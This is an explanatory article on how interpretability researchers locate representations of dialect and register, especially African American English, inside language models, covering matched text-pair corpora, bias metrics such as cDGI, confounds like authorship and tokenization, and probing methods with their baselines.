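# Locating internal representations of dialect and register inside language models

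## What dialect, sociolect and register are, and what it means to locate them in a model

Language varies with who is using it and on what occasion. Large language models pick up much of this variation from the text they learn to predict, and their output can change when a user writes the same request in another dialect or tone. Interpretability researchers, who study what a neural network computes between input and output, try to find which layers, units and patterns of numbers in the network distinguish a sentence in one variety from its counterpart in another.

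The practical worry is that models treat users differently because of how they write, even if the users don't mention race, region or class. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, distinguish two harms. In a quality-of-service harm, a model works less well for some users because its training text contains little of their language. In a stereotyping harm, it produces demeaning descriptions of a group, no matter who is asking. Dialect makes the two harder to separate, because a model can apply the stereotype to the person who wrote the prompt. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that every model family tested reasoned less well on problems in African American English (AAE) than on the same problems in standard English. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports dialect stereotypes in models from ten institutional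 and national contexts.

### Varieties of a language

Linguists use the word *variety* for any kind of language they want to single out, from English as a whole to the speeches of one politician. The word lets them avoid deciding what counts as a language and what counts as a dialect. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) points out that this distinction is usually political. For example, Swedes and Norwegians generally understand each other, yet Swedish and Norwegian count as separate languages, while the different kinds of Chinese are popularly considered one language even though their speakers do not understand each other.

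Grieve and colleagues distinguish dialects, which depend on who is speaking (their region, nation, class or ethnicity), from registers, which depend on the situation (the medium, setting or topic). Linguists often divide variation by speaker further, and *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) lists variation by place and variation by social group separately. A variety that belongs to a social group, such as a class, an ethnic group or a gender, is a sociolect. These terms overlap, so one variety can fit several of them. *DrawL* (Williams, Fitzmorris and colleagues, 2024) uses dialect as the umbrella term and calls AAE a dialect, a sociolect and an ethnolect (the variety of an ethnic group).

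Formality is the best-studied dimension of register, and people easily mistake it for dialect. Trudgill, in *Standard English*, argues that the two are independent. He calls formality "style" and uses "register" only for topic, which is narrower than how most work on language models uses the term. Three of the four sentences below are his, and the other is a tweet.

| | More formal | Less formal |
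|---|---|---|
| Standard English | Father was exceedingly fatigued subsequent to his extensive peregrination | The old man was bloody knackered after his long trip |
| Another dialect | Father were very tired after his lengthy journey | I be tripping bruh |

The sentence about the knackered old man is standard English because its grammar is standard, and swearing does not change a speaker's dialect. The sentence with "Father were" is in a dialect of northern England, yet its phrase "lengthy journey" is rather formal. Topic is also independent of dialect. "There was two eskers what we saw in them U-shaped valleys" combines vocabulary from physical geography with nonstandard grammar, and Trudgill describes philosophy professors in Berne discussing Kant in their local Swiss German. On this account, standard English is one dialect among others, native to perhaps 12 to 15 per cent of people in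 Britain.

Dialect and register can vary independently in principle, but in practice they are correlated. By convention, English speakers mostly use the standard dialect on formal occasions, and the text models learn from presumably has the same correlation. A researcher who compares AAE tweets with edited news prose is comparing opposite corners of the table, where both dialect and formality differ, so any difference inside the model may reflect dialect, informality or some mixture.

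Speakers can change register without changing dialect, for example by saying "fatigued" instead of "knackered". They can also change dialect. In *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, Pullum describes two shop workers who chat in AAE and switch towards standard grammar when a white customer comes in.

Slang is narrower than a dialect, sociolect or register. It consists of vivid, colloquial words and phrases favoured by a subculture, and it has no grammar of its own. Pullum compares mistaking it for a dialect to confusing a sprinkle of hot sauce with a dinner. Much slang gives new senses to old words. The experiments in *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) rely on this property, using some sentences in which "fire" means a blaze and others in which it is used to praise a film.

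### Three markers of African American English

African American English (AAE) is the English dialect that this research has examined most closely. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that it has more than 30 million speakers. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) notes that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all its speakers are African American. After a school board in Oakland, California, was ridiculed for recognising its pupils' AAE, the Linguistic Society of America passed a resolution that called the variety "systematic and rule-governed" and rejected the labels "slang" and "broken English".

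In African American English (AAE), habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly. "He be working" means that he usually works, or works from time to time, while "He working", without "be", means that he is working now. APiCS's *African American English*, a survey chapter in the Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures, accepts "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" but rejects the same sentence about a single pool, because one pool's location is fixed and doesn't recur. Outsiders get this wrong. Pullum examines 32 words of AAE dialogue that a *Washington Post* columnist invented for comic effect in 1996, and repeatedly finds "be" where the speaker means right now. A program that generates AAE by inserting "be" into standard sentences could make the same mistake.

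Completive "done" comes before a verb and presents the event as finished, with a result that still holds. "She done finished" means that she has already finished. This "done" is a different word from the standard participle, and the two can appear next to each other. APiCS gives an example that amounts to "Sue done done farm work", meaning that Sue has done farm work before.

In negative concord, several words mark a single negation. "Ain't nobody called" means that nobody called. Pullum compares it to the Italian *Non ha telefonato nessuno* (literally "not has telephoned no one"), which nobody considers illogical. Cockney and other working-class dialects of English also have negative concord, so it cannot identify AAE by itself.

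These markers appear in ordinary writing. Blodgett and colleagues used census data on the neighbourhoods of Twitter users to build two collections of tweets, one aligned with African American demographics and the other with white demographics. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as frequent in the first collection as in the second, and completive "done" about 9 times. Some spellings also reflect the dialect's pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't". A model that works on text therefore has many cues to the dialect, some grammatical and some only a matter of spelling.

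### What a model holds inside

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Dialect affects this step. In Yang's example, "building" may be one token, while "buildin'" is split into "build", "in" and an apostrophe.

The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In current models, each vector usually has thousands of numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. The feed-forward part's individual units are the neurons that later experiments single out. Both parts add their results to the vector rather than overwriting it, so each token carries a running sum through the stack. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and its value for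 one token at one layer is a hidden state. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

In "he be working", the vector for "be" starts out the same as in "to be or not to be". After one or more layers of attention, it can also encode that "he" came just before, which in standard English would call for "is". But a typical language model can't use later tokens, so it can represent the whole construction only from "working" onwards. Researchers therefore have to choose a token as well as a layer. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* uses the last token of the context, whose vector can draw on everything before it, while Kialy and colleagues use the slang word itself.

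A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a property of the text can correspond to such an arrow, so hidden states for AAE would lie further along it than hidden states for standard English. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, find much better support for the weak form of the hypothesis, that some properties work this way, than for the strong form, that all do. The easiest way to get a candidate direction for a dialect is to run matched texts through the model, subtract the hidden state for each standard version from that for its dialect counterpart, and average the differences. The resulting dialect direction also includes anything else that differed consistently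 between the two sets of texts, such as informality.

Two further tools read hidden states without intervening in the model. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as dialect, from hidden states alone. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature responds to one recognisable condition. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) explains that they can check this by looking at the inputs that activate the feature most.

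Other tools change the model's computation as it runs. Steering adds a direction to the hidden states or rescales chosen neurons. Activation patching copies hidden states from one run into another, say from the run on a standard sentence into the run on its AAE version, to see what changes in the output. Ablation removes a neuron, a feature or a direction from the computation.

"SAE" stands for Standard American English in papers on dialect, including Yang's and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, but for sparse autoencoder in interpretability papers, including the one by Kialy and colleagues. "SAE features" could therefore mean the grammatical traits of standard English or the units of an autoencoder, and the two literatures now overlap enough that readers could confuse them. Linguists also call habitual "be" a "feature" of AAE, so "marker" is the safer word for a grammatical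 trait.

### Encoded, used, removable

"Locating dialect" in a model can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A model encodes dialect if its hidden states contain enough information to tell varieties apart. A probe that succeeds on texts it has not seen before is evidence of this, but of little else. According to Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, the method's central weakness is that the probe is trained separately from the model, so it may pick up information the model does not use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that probing between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of the information present in networks, but that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from its presence.

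To show that a model uses dialect information, researchers have to change the representation and observe the effect on the output. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) did this for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. It removed each property from the hidden states, measured how the model's predictions changed, and concluded that high probe accuracy does not mean that the model relies on the property. Because any removal can be expected to do some damage, it also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports a further requirement from this literature, that a good intervention should change one factor, affect as little else as possible, and test a prediction from linguistic theory. For AAE, one might predict that a model without its information about negative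 concord would take "ain't nobody called" to mean that somebody did.

It is harder still to tell whether dialect can be removed without other damage. Bartoszcze and colleagues explain that networks seem to represent more properties than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap and editing one may disturb others. Dialect adds a further difficulty because its markers carry meaning. A model that could no longer tell "he be working" from "he working" might well describe the two speakers in the same terms, but it would also lose the difference between working regularly and working right now. A convincing removal would have to make biased outputs rarer without lowering scores on comprehension of dialect text, and a probe's failure to detect dialect would establish neither.

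If the information a model uses to parse habitual "be" is separate from whatever links AAE to a low opinion of the speaker, someone editing the model could in principle weaken that link without affecting the grammar. If both are represented along the same direction, weakening the link would also make the model worse at understanding AAE.

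## Building text pairs that differ in dialect but not in meaning

A dialect direction is an average over many pairs of matched texts, so its accuracy depends on how well they are matched. Averaging cancels random differences, such as length when the AAE text is longer in some pairs and shorter in others. Consistent differences, such as informality, remain, and we can't tell from the vector alone which part of it is dialect. Probes and activation patching can also pick up differences unrelated to dialect.

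Ideally, the two texts in a pair would have the same meaning, tone and formality. People seldom write the same thing in two dialects, so researchers usually start with text in one dialect and convert it to the other by hand, with a set of rules or with a language model.

### Where the pairs come from

The most controlled method is to write both versions of each text by hand. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) used 15 self-introductions and 20 messages, each in both varieties, with markers from a published inventory. This makes it possible to keep the content identical, but 35 pairs are very few for training a probe. The study included 144,402 responses from 19 models, but its main test compares only 15 or 20 pair averages because repeated queries about the same texts don't add new pairs.

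For *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (2020), Groenwold, Ou and colleagues paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,019 real AAE tweets in standard English. The workers rewrote the last five words of each tweet separately from the rest, which kept the two versions close in structure and length (about 21 words for AAE and 22 for standard English). The AAE is natural, but the workers were not required to speak AAE themselves. Native AAE speakers checked a sample from 156 random pairs and found that 90% preserved the intended meaning.

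Rules can convert text in the other direction, from standard English to dialect. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses 11 rules for AAE, each of which changes a sentence where a grammatical condition holds. The rule for negative concord turns "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera". For each of 2,556 converted sentences, three AAE speakers from Atlanta judged whether the grammar made sense. Majorities accepted 91% to 98% of the conversions, depending on the rule, but for one rule all three speakers agreed only 58% of the time. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 189 grammatical traits and 50 English dialects. Its 72 annotators accepted more than 81% of the conversions for every rule tested, although only one of them spoke urban AAE.

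Rules let a researcher insert a single dialect marker and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged, which no other method does as cleanly. But the resulting text is less realistic. Multi-VALUE, for example, doesn't change vocabulary, uses the spellings that linguists use, and can insert more markers than a speaker would.

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 prompts from seven reasoning benchmarks. Other AAE speakers checked that the results sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that the numbers and conditions were unchanged. Each prompt in the resulting ReDial corpus has a known correct answer, so researchers can measure comprehension directly. But the AAE was written on request, about logic puzzles and code, with one writer per prompt. Yang also had to fix small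 errors before reusing the corpus, including a prompt in which "python_function" had replaced "sequence".

The two teams disagree about whether rule-made dialect is too hard or too easy for models. Ziems and colleagues found that models did slightly worse on synthetic Indian English than on a version corrected by speakers, and attributed this to the density of markers. Lin and colleagues found that rule-made AAE hurt model performance less than AAE written by speakers, even at the highest density. Both can be right, because the speakers did different tasks. Those in the Multi-VALUE study corrected the converter's output, so their versions could not show what the rules had left out. Lin's annotators wrote freely and used phrases that no rule about verb forms would produce, such as "wrap it up" where the original prompt had "encode the answer".

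A language model can also write the dialect version of each text. For *EnDive* (2025), GPT-4o converted benchmark questions into five dialects after seeing three example translations for each. This is cheap, but models write AAE differently from the people who speak it. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, prompted three models to produce AAE interviews and tweets. In real interviews, "ain't" appeared in about 85 of every 10,000 sentences, while one model used it in 254 and another in fewer than one. Llama 3 8B used habitual "be" 14% as often as human speakers. These models chose their own content, so a newer model translating a given sentence might do better, but the results are reason enough not to assume that machine-written AAE matches real usage.

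### REAL-AAE

REAL-AAE, the corpus released with *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, pairs natural AAE with machine-translated standard English. The AAE comes from tweets in the TwitterAAE corpus of Blodgett and colleagues. Keeping only tweets with at least ten words and removing user names, links and non-ASCII characters left 17,495 tweets. Gemini 3 Flash translated each one into standard English, then translated the standard version back into AAE. Sixteen translations failed, ten because of the model's safety filter. Each of the remaining 17,479 items contains an original tweet, a standard version and a back-translation.

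The back-translation is meant to reveal translation drift, which is any change of content during translation. If the standard version has lost something, the model can only recover it by guessing, so the back-translation should differ from the original. Originals and back-translations averaged 0.95 out of 1 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. This is indirect evidence about the standard version, because the comparison doesn't include it.

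Three native AAE speakers from the research team, none of them from the South, then judged 2,000 of the triplets. They answered whether the standard version kept the tweet's meaning and sentiment, and whether the original and the back-translation sounded like natural AAE. The abstract of *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports "91.3% semantic agreement", which is the share of items on which all three annotators gave the same answer, not the share of accurate translations. They were unanimous least often (79.6%) on whether the back-translations sounded natural.

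A check with a separate sentiment classifier was less reassuring. The classifier assigned the same label to the tweet and its standard version in 14,234 of the 17,479 cases (81%). Where the labels differed, the standard version was labelled more positive 2,154 times and more negative 1,091 times. Either Gemini softened some of the tweets or the classifier rates AAE as more negative than it is. Groenwold and colleagues found the same pattern in one classifier's scores for human rewrites, which suggests that the classifier is the cause, although human rewriters may also soften the text.

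### Conditional Dialect Group Invariance

An audit has to separate these two explanations. The simplest metric, Dialect Group Invariance (DGI), is the share of pairs in which a model gives the AAE text and the standard text the same label. A low score could come from dialect bias or from bad translations. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* therefore introduces a conditional version, cDGI, which counts only the items whose label survives back-translation:

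cDGI = P(y_AAE = y_standard | y_AAE = y_back)

Here each y is the label the model under test gives to one of the three texts. The metric also excludes any item whose back-translation the annotators found unnatural, because a back-translation that had drifted towards standard English would be a poor control.

Suppose a model labels the sentiment of 1,000 tweets that pass the naturalness check:

| | Standard version gets the same label as the tweet | Standard version gets a different label |
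|---|---|---|
| Back-translation gets the same label as the tweet | 765 | 135 |
| Back-translation gets a different label | 35 | 65 |

DGI uses the whole table, so it is (765 + 35) / 1,000 = 0.80. cDGI uses only the top row, so it is 765 / 900 = 0.85. In this example, removing the unstable items lowers disagreement from 20% to 15%, so three quarters of it remains.

The audit covered six open-weight models, which sorted posts into positive, negative and neutral:

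| Model | DGI | Label survives back-translation | cDGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.849 | 0.95 | 0.866 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.814 | 0.94 | 0.827 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.795 | 0.91 | 0.815 |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 0.780 | 0.97 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 0.491 | 0.46 | 0.583 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.468 | 0.50 | 0.525 |

The survival rates equal the share of items on which all three labels match, divided by cDGI without the naturalness check. Both of these inputs are also published.

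Conditioning raises the scores by only 0.01 to 0.09, and 82% to 95% of the original disagreement remains. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* concludes that translation drift explains only a small part of the gap. The survival rates support this for the first four models. These models change their label for 3% to 9% of tweets when Gemini rewords the tweet in AAE, but for 15% to 22% when Gemini puts it into standard English.

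Llama 3.1 70B and the DeepSeek model, which have the two lowest scores, change about half their labels when a tweet is reworded within AAE, about as often as when its dialect changes. This looks more like unstable classification than sensitivity to dialect. Llama's 0.525 therefore doesn't show that it is the most dialect-biased of the six models. On these figures, Phi-3 has the largest gap between the two rates of label change.

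The condition can also miss some drift. Suppose a model labels texts as negative because they are in AAE. If Gemini softens an angry tweet, the model labels the standard version neutral, but it labels the back-translation negative because that text is in AAE again. The item stays in the count, and cDGI attributes the whole change to dialect even though part of it came from the softening.

### Checking that the meaning matches

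Similarity scores such as 0.95 are hard to interpret without a comparison. Yang calibrated them using an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. For comparison, Yang used the same standard sentences with typos, with odd capitalisation, or translated into six other languages.

| Comparison with the standard text | Multi-VALUE | Tweets from Groenwold and colleagues |
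|---|---|---|
| Dialect version | above 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Typos, odd capitals and translations | 0.66 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.96 |

Unrelated texts scored 0.41 on average. The rule-made pairs scored higher than every control. The tweet pairs scored higher than the translations, texts with odd capitals and texts with 15% of their characters deleted, but lower than texts with 5% of their characters replaced (0.956) or with random characters inserted (0.951). Yang also checked whether the embedding model was giving higher scores to more predictable text, and found that such text tended to score lower.

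Checking pairs for embedding similarity rules out large differences in meaning, but it is much weaker evidence about small ones. Pairs made by rules share most of their words, so they would score highly even if a rule changed the meaning slightly. "He be working" and "he is working" are close in any embedding space, but they mean different things. Researchers still need speakers of the dialect to check for differences that small.

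### What else differs between the two sides

Two texts with exactly the same meaning can still differ in ways unrelated to dialect. Topic is the easiest confound to handle, because both texts in a pair share a topic and the subtraction removes most of it. Topic becomes a problem again if researchers compare unpaired texts from the African American-aligned and white-aligned halves of TwitterAAE. A direction learned from tweets may also fail on essays or job applications.

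Length and tokenization are harder to match. Yang found that AAE tweets needed 0.07 more tokens per word than their standard rewrites, averaged over several current and older tokenizers. A researcher who reads the last token's hidden state therefore reads it at a later position for the AAE text, and often after a fragment of a word. Tokenizing both texts character by character removes the uneven splitting of words. Research on slang can avoid the problem by using the same word in two senses.

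AAE text is also less predictable to models. Lin and colleagues measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text, for Llama 3.1 70B on the prompts in ReDial. It averaged 17.5 on the AAE prompts and 9.4 on the standard ones. A direction that seems to encode dialect could therefore partly encode predictability. Lin and colleagues controlled for the difference by adding typos to the standard prompts until their perplexity matched that of the AAE prompts, and a similar control would work for hidden states.

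Spelling is a particular problem in tweets. Some AAE spellings reflect pronunciation, but Blodgett and colleagues also found many that don't, such as "dnt" and "dwn", which they described as specific to online communities. One REAL-AAE tweet includes "When Im On Hold For less Then 1 Minute". Mistral preferred the standard continuation, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* presents this as the model correcting the dialect. But the two continuations differ almost entirely in spelling and capitalization, so a model that simply prefers standard spelling and capitalization would make the same choice. In another example from the paper, the main difference is "wanna" for "want to", which is informal English in many dialects.

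Profanity can end up on only one side of a pair. Groenwold and colleagues told their workers to replace the n-word but keep swearing that was not specific to AAE, so the slur should be missing from the standard side by design. In REAL-AAE, Gemini turned one user's "bull ish" into "nonsense". The word list in *VALUE* can add a slur by turning "dude" into a form of the n-word. *VALUE* also notes that "ass" in "I divorced his ass" functions much like a pronoun, so deleting every word that looks obscene would also remove some of the grammar. A researcher can instead drop the affected pairs and see whether the direction changes.

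Finally, Blodgett and colleagues inferred the AAE label from census data and did not ask anyone what dialect they spoke. They averaged the racial make-up of the areas each user tweeted from, which typically had 600 to 3,000 residents, and fitted a statistical model linking those averages to the users' words. They call the census figures "a rough proxy". Both tweet corpora rely on this inference, so some of their "AAE" is probably ordinary casual English from particular neighbourhoods.

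### Who wrote the text

The most serious confound in REAL-AAE is authorship. People wrote the AAE texts, which are all tweets, while Gemini wrote all the standard texts. Language models write in recognisable ways, such as with consistent punctuation and complete sentences. A probe could therefore score highly on these pairs by distinguishing human from machine writing, and a dialect direction extracted from them would point partly from machine writing towards human writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* steers with a direction extracted from 7,000 such pairs.

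| Corpus | AAE side | Standard side |
|---|---|---|
| Groenwold and colleagues | Twitter users | Crowd workers |
| ReDial (Lin and colleagues) | Hired AAE speakers | Existing benchmarks |
| Multi-VALUE (Ziems and colleagues) | Rules applied to the standard text | Existing benchmarks |
| *EnDive* | GPT-4o | Existing benchmarks |
| REAL-AAE | Twitter users | Gemini 3 Flash |

Careful rewriting seems to leave traces in the text even when people do it. When Groenwold and colleagues showed people the endings of their original pairs and asked which was more likely to be machine-generated, 48% chose the standard rewrite and 31% chose the tweet, although people had written both.

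The back-translations offer a way to measure the effect, because the difference between a tweet and its standard version splits exactly into two parts:

tweet − standard = (tweet − back-translation) + (back-translation − standard)

Each term is a hidden state at the same layer. In the first bracket, both texts are in AAE, but one is by a person and the other by Gemini. In the second, both are by Gemini but differ in dialect. Averaging each bracket over the corpus gives two directions. If the usual dialect direction lies close to the second, authorship contributes little to it, but if it lies close to the first, much of what looks like dialect may be a sign of human writing. Researchers could also train a probe to tell back-translations from standard versions, then test it on the human-written pairs from Groenwold and colleagues.

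The split is imperfect because the second bracket contains Gemini's version of AAE. If Gemini underuses habitual "be", as the models tested by Dunlap and McCoy did, the missing markers end up in the first bracket and make authorship look more important than it is. If Gemini overuses "ain't", the second bracket is partly a caricature. Keeping only back-translations that speakers judged natural would help, but it would limit the test to the 2,000 annotated items.

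Another check would use *EnDive*, where the machine wrote the dialect side instead of the standard side, which came from existing benchmarks. A direction that encodes dialect should point roughly the same way in both corpora, while any component due to machine writing should reverse. A strong match would be good evidence that the direction does not mainly encode who wrote the text. A weak match would be hard to interpret because tweets and benchmark questions differ in many other respects.

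## Reading dialect from hidden states with probes

A probe is the simplest test of whether a model encodes dialect. Probes tell AAE from standard English almost perfectly, but a probe for 26 varieties of Arabic is right at most a quarter of the time, and both results are easy to misread.

### Fitting a probe

The researcher runs every text through the model, saves the hidden states and trains the probe on them. The usual choice is logistic regression. For two varieties, it computes

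P(AAE | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to fit the probabilities to the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. If there are more than two varieties, each has its own weights, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The probe's weights also define a direction, but it can differ from the dialect direction. Training favours any number in the hidden state that reliably separates the varieties, even if the difference is tiny. The dialect direction is the average difference between the varieties' hidden states, so large differences count most, whether or not they are reliable.

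Researchers usually fit a separate probe at each layer, since information can be easier to read from some layers than from others. For example, Van Koevering and Field (2026) found in *It's How You Ask* that a model encodes gender-associated language in its early layers. Researchers who report only the best layer should choose it using texts outside the test set, or its score will be slightly too high.

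The probe also needs one vector per example. In *From FusHa to Folk*, Khalak, Issam and Spanakis (2026) probed Arabic models, predicting a word's part of speech from the hidden state of its last piece and a sentence's sentiment from the average hidden state of all its tokens. Averaging includes every dialect marker in a text, but it dilutes a single "done" in a long paragraph. The last token's hidden state contains only what attention has carried forward to it.

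Finally, the researcher tests the probe on texts it has not seen, for example by training on 80% of the texts and testing on the other 20%. In five-fold cross-validation, each fifth of the texts serves once as the test set. Accuracy on the training texts is uninformative when a hidden state has more numbers than there are texts, because some set of weights will almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. For example, a hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, while the ReDial corpus has about 2,400 texts.

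### What a score has to beat

A probe's high score on unseen texts can still come from the words alone. To check this, researchers train another classifier that uses only the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses logistic regression to predict the label from each prompt's word counts, with less weight on words that occur in most prompts (TF-IDF). The study also tried sequences of three to five characters, which worked best. Character sequences should suit dialect too, because they capture spellings such as "buildin'" even in words that were not in the training texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model's internals only if it beats both a text-only classifier and always guessing the more common label.

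These baselines can be strong. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), a classifier using only word counts identified the cognitive level of a question 73% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. Dialects differ much more visibly in words and spelling than cognitive levels do, so a text-only classifier for AAE is likely to do even better. If it reaches 99% accuracy, a probe can barely improve on it, and the researcher needs harder test texts.

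*Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes and text-only classifiers on 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were right on 79% of them and the stronger text-only classifiers on about 62%. A similar test set for dialect could include standard English sentences that quote AAE words, and AAE sentences made entirely of standard words, such as "She done finished".

Another baseline applies the probe to the vectors that enter the first layer, as *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) does for grammatical categories. Each of these vectors reflects its token but not the surrounding words. If a probe at layer 15 does no better, its score is not evidence that the layers in between have computed anything about dialect.

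Training a probe on shuffled labels can reveal flaws in the probing procedure. For matched texts, a coin flip can decide which text in each pair is labeled AAE, which keeps the topics and the number of texts per label unchanged. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly shuffles labels only within groups. A probe trained on coin-flip labels should score about 50% on unseen pairs. A clearly higher score suggests a flaw, such as choosing the best layer on the test set.

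Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), gave each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's label. They subtracted the probe's score on this task from its score on the real labels and called the difference selectivity. On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy, which is a good reason to use logistic regression. Pimentel and colleagues objected, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), that the control task differs from real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. Similarly, "be" is habitual in some AAE sentences and ordinary in others.

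Random labels cannot reveal a confound, because they break the label's link to informality as well as to dialect. A probe that detects only informality therefore passes this control.

Testing a probe on held-out topics is stricter. ReDial covers algorithms, logic, mathematics and planning, so a probe could be trained on three of these and tested on the fourth. Holding out writers would also help, because only 13 people wrote ReDial's AAE and a probe could learn their writing habits instead of the dialect.

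Testing a probe on markers it wasn't trained on can help show whether the model represents AAE as one thing or only as a list of separate traits. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* sorts AAE markers into auxiliary, aspectual, preverbal and syntactic classes. A researcher could train a probe on pairs that differ only in aspectual markers, such as habitual "be", and test it on pairs that differ only in negative concord. If the probe succeeded, that would mean the two markers change the hidden state in a similar way. They might do so only because both are nonstandard or hard to predict, so the researcher should also test the probe on typos and other dialects.

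Before most of this research, Demszky, Sharma and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to detect 22 individual markers of Indian English in *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features*. They could write search patterns for only five of the markers. For ten grammatical markers, they trained on 113 sentences, or roughly five minimal pairs per marker, such as "I was there yesterday only" and "I was there just yesterday". The average score was 0.848, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Markers tied to a specific word were easiest to detect (0.94 for "only" and 0.96 for "itself"), while the score for a missing "are", as in "my parents from Gujarat", was 0.75. Because they fine-tuned the whole network, these scores measure what it could learn about dialect rather than what its hidden states already contained, which a probe would test.

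### African American English against standard English

Yang trained logistic regressions to tell AAE from standard English using the hidden states of nine instruction-tuned models. The texts came from a corrected version of ReDial, and Yang took each hidden state from the step where the model gives its answer. Yang then repeated the experiment with every word split into single characters, without retraining the models. The table gives accuracy in five-fold cross-validation, where guessing would score 50%.

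| Model | Usual tokens (%) | Single characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 99.8 | 86.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 100.0 | 97.5 |

Information about dialect therefore remains in the hidden states until the model answers. The results were stable whether the model answered directly or reasoned step by step first, although written reasoning can repeat phrases from the prompt. The character-level results show that the probe does not depend on the tokenizer splitting AAE words into more pieces.

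But "wanna" is still recognizable when it is split into five letters. Yang compares the probes with guessing, not with a text-only classifier, and the words in ReDial reveal a lot about which dialect a text is in. In another experiment, Yang lists tokens that occur on only one side of the dialect corpora, including "wanna" and "lil" on the dialect side and "Calculate" and "regardless" on the standard side. A classifier that counted such words might do as well as the probe without any access to the model.

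Predictability is another possible cue. In Yang's study, the AAE version was harder for the models to predict in 96% of ReDial pairs, on average. The probe sees one prompt at a time, so it can't compare the two versions, but if the hidden state reflected how surprising the text had been, the probe would get much of its accuracy from that.

High probe accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.7 percentage points lower on AAE prompts than on standard ones, while Qwen 3 8B scored only 1.5 points lower. Yet the probes identified the dialect almost equally well in both models, with 99.4% accuracy in Llama and 100% in Qwen.

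### How paired texts differ from layer to layer

Yang also compared the hidden states of the two versions of a text at each layer. Yang averaged each version's hidden states over all tokens and computed the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point the same way. This experiment used the tweets from Groenwold and colleagues and the rule-made pairs from Multi-VALUE, and it covered the base and instruction-tuned versions of the nine models.

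The hidden states of the two versions differ at first because the versions contain different tokens. They quickly become more similar in the middle layers, then diverge again near the output, where the model predicts particular next words. Similarity at the last layer was significantly below its peak in 502 of 504 combinations of model, corpus and type of rewriting.

Typos, odd capitals and translations into other languages produce the same curve, so the curve is not specific to dialect. It therefore doesn't establish that the middle layers remove dialect and keep the meaning. Part of the rise may also be unrelated to how the texts were paired, because hidden states occupy a narrow cone and any two of them are similar. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found that two randomly chosen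 hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers they examined in 21 models. Interpreting the curve requires the similarity of unrelated texts at each layer as a baseline.

A probe can also decode dialect perfectly when the two versions of a text have very similar hidden states. Suppose all hidden states are about 100 units long and AAE moves them 10 units along a direction in which they otherwise hardly vary. The two versions then have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but a probe could separate them without error.

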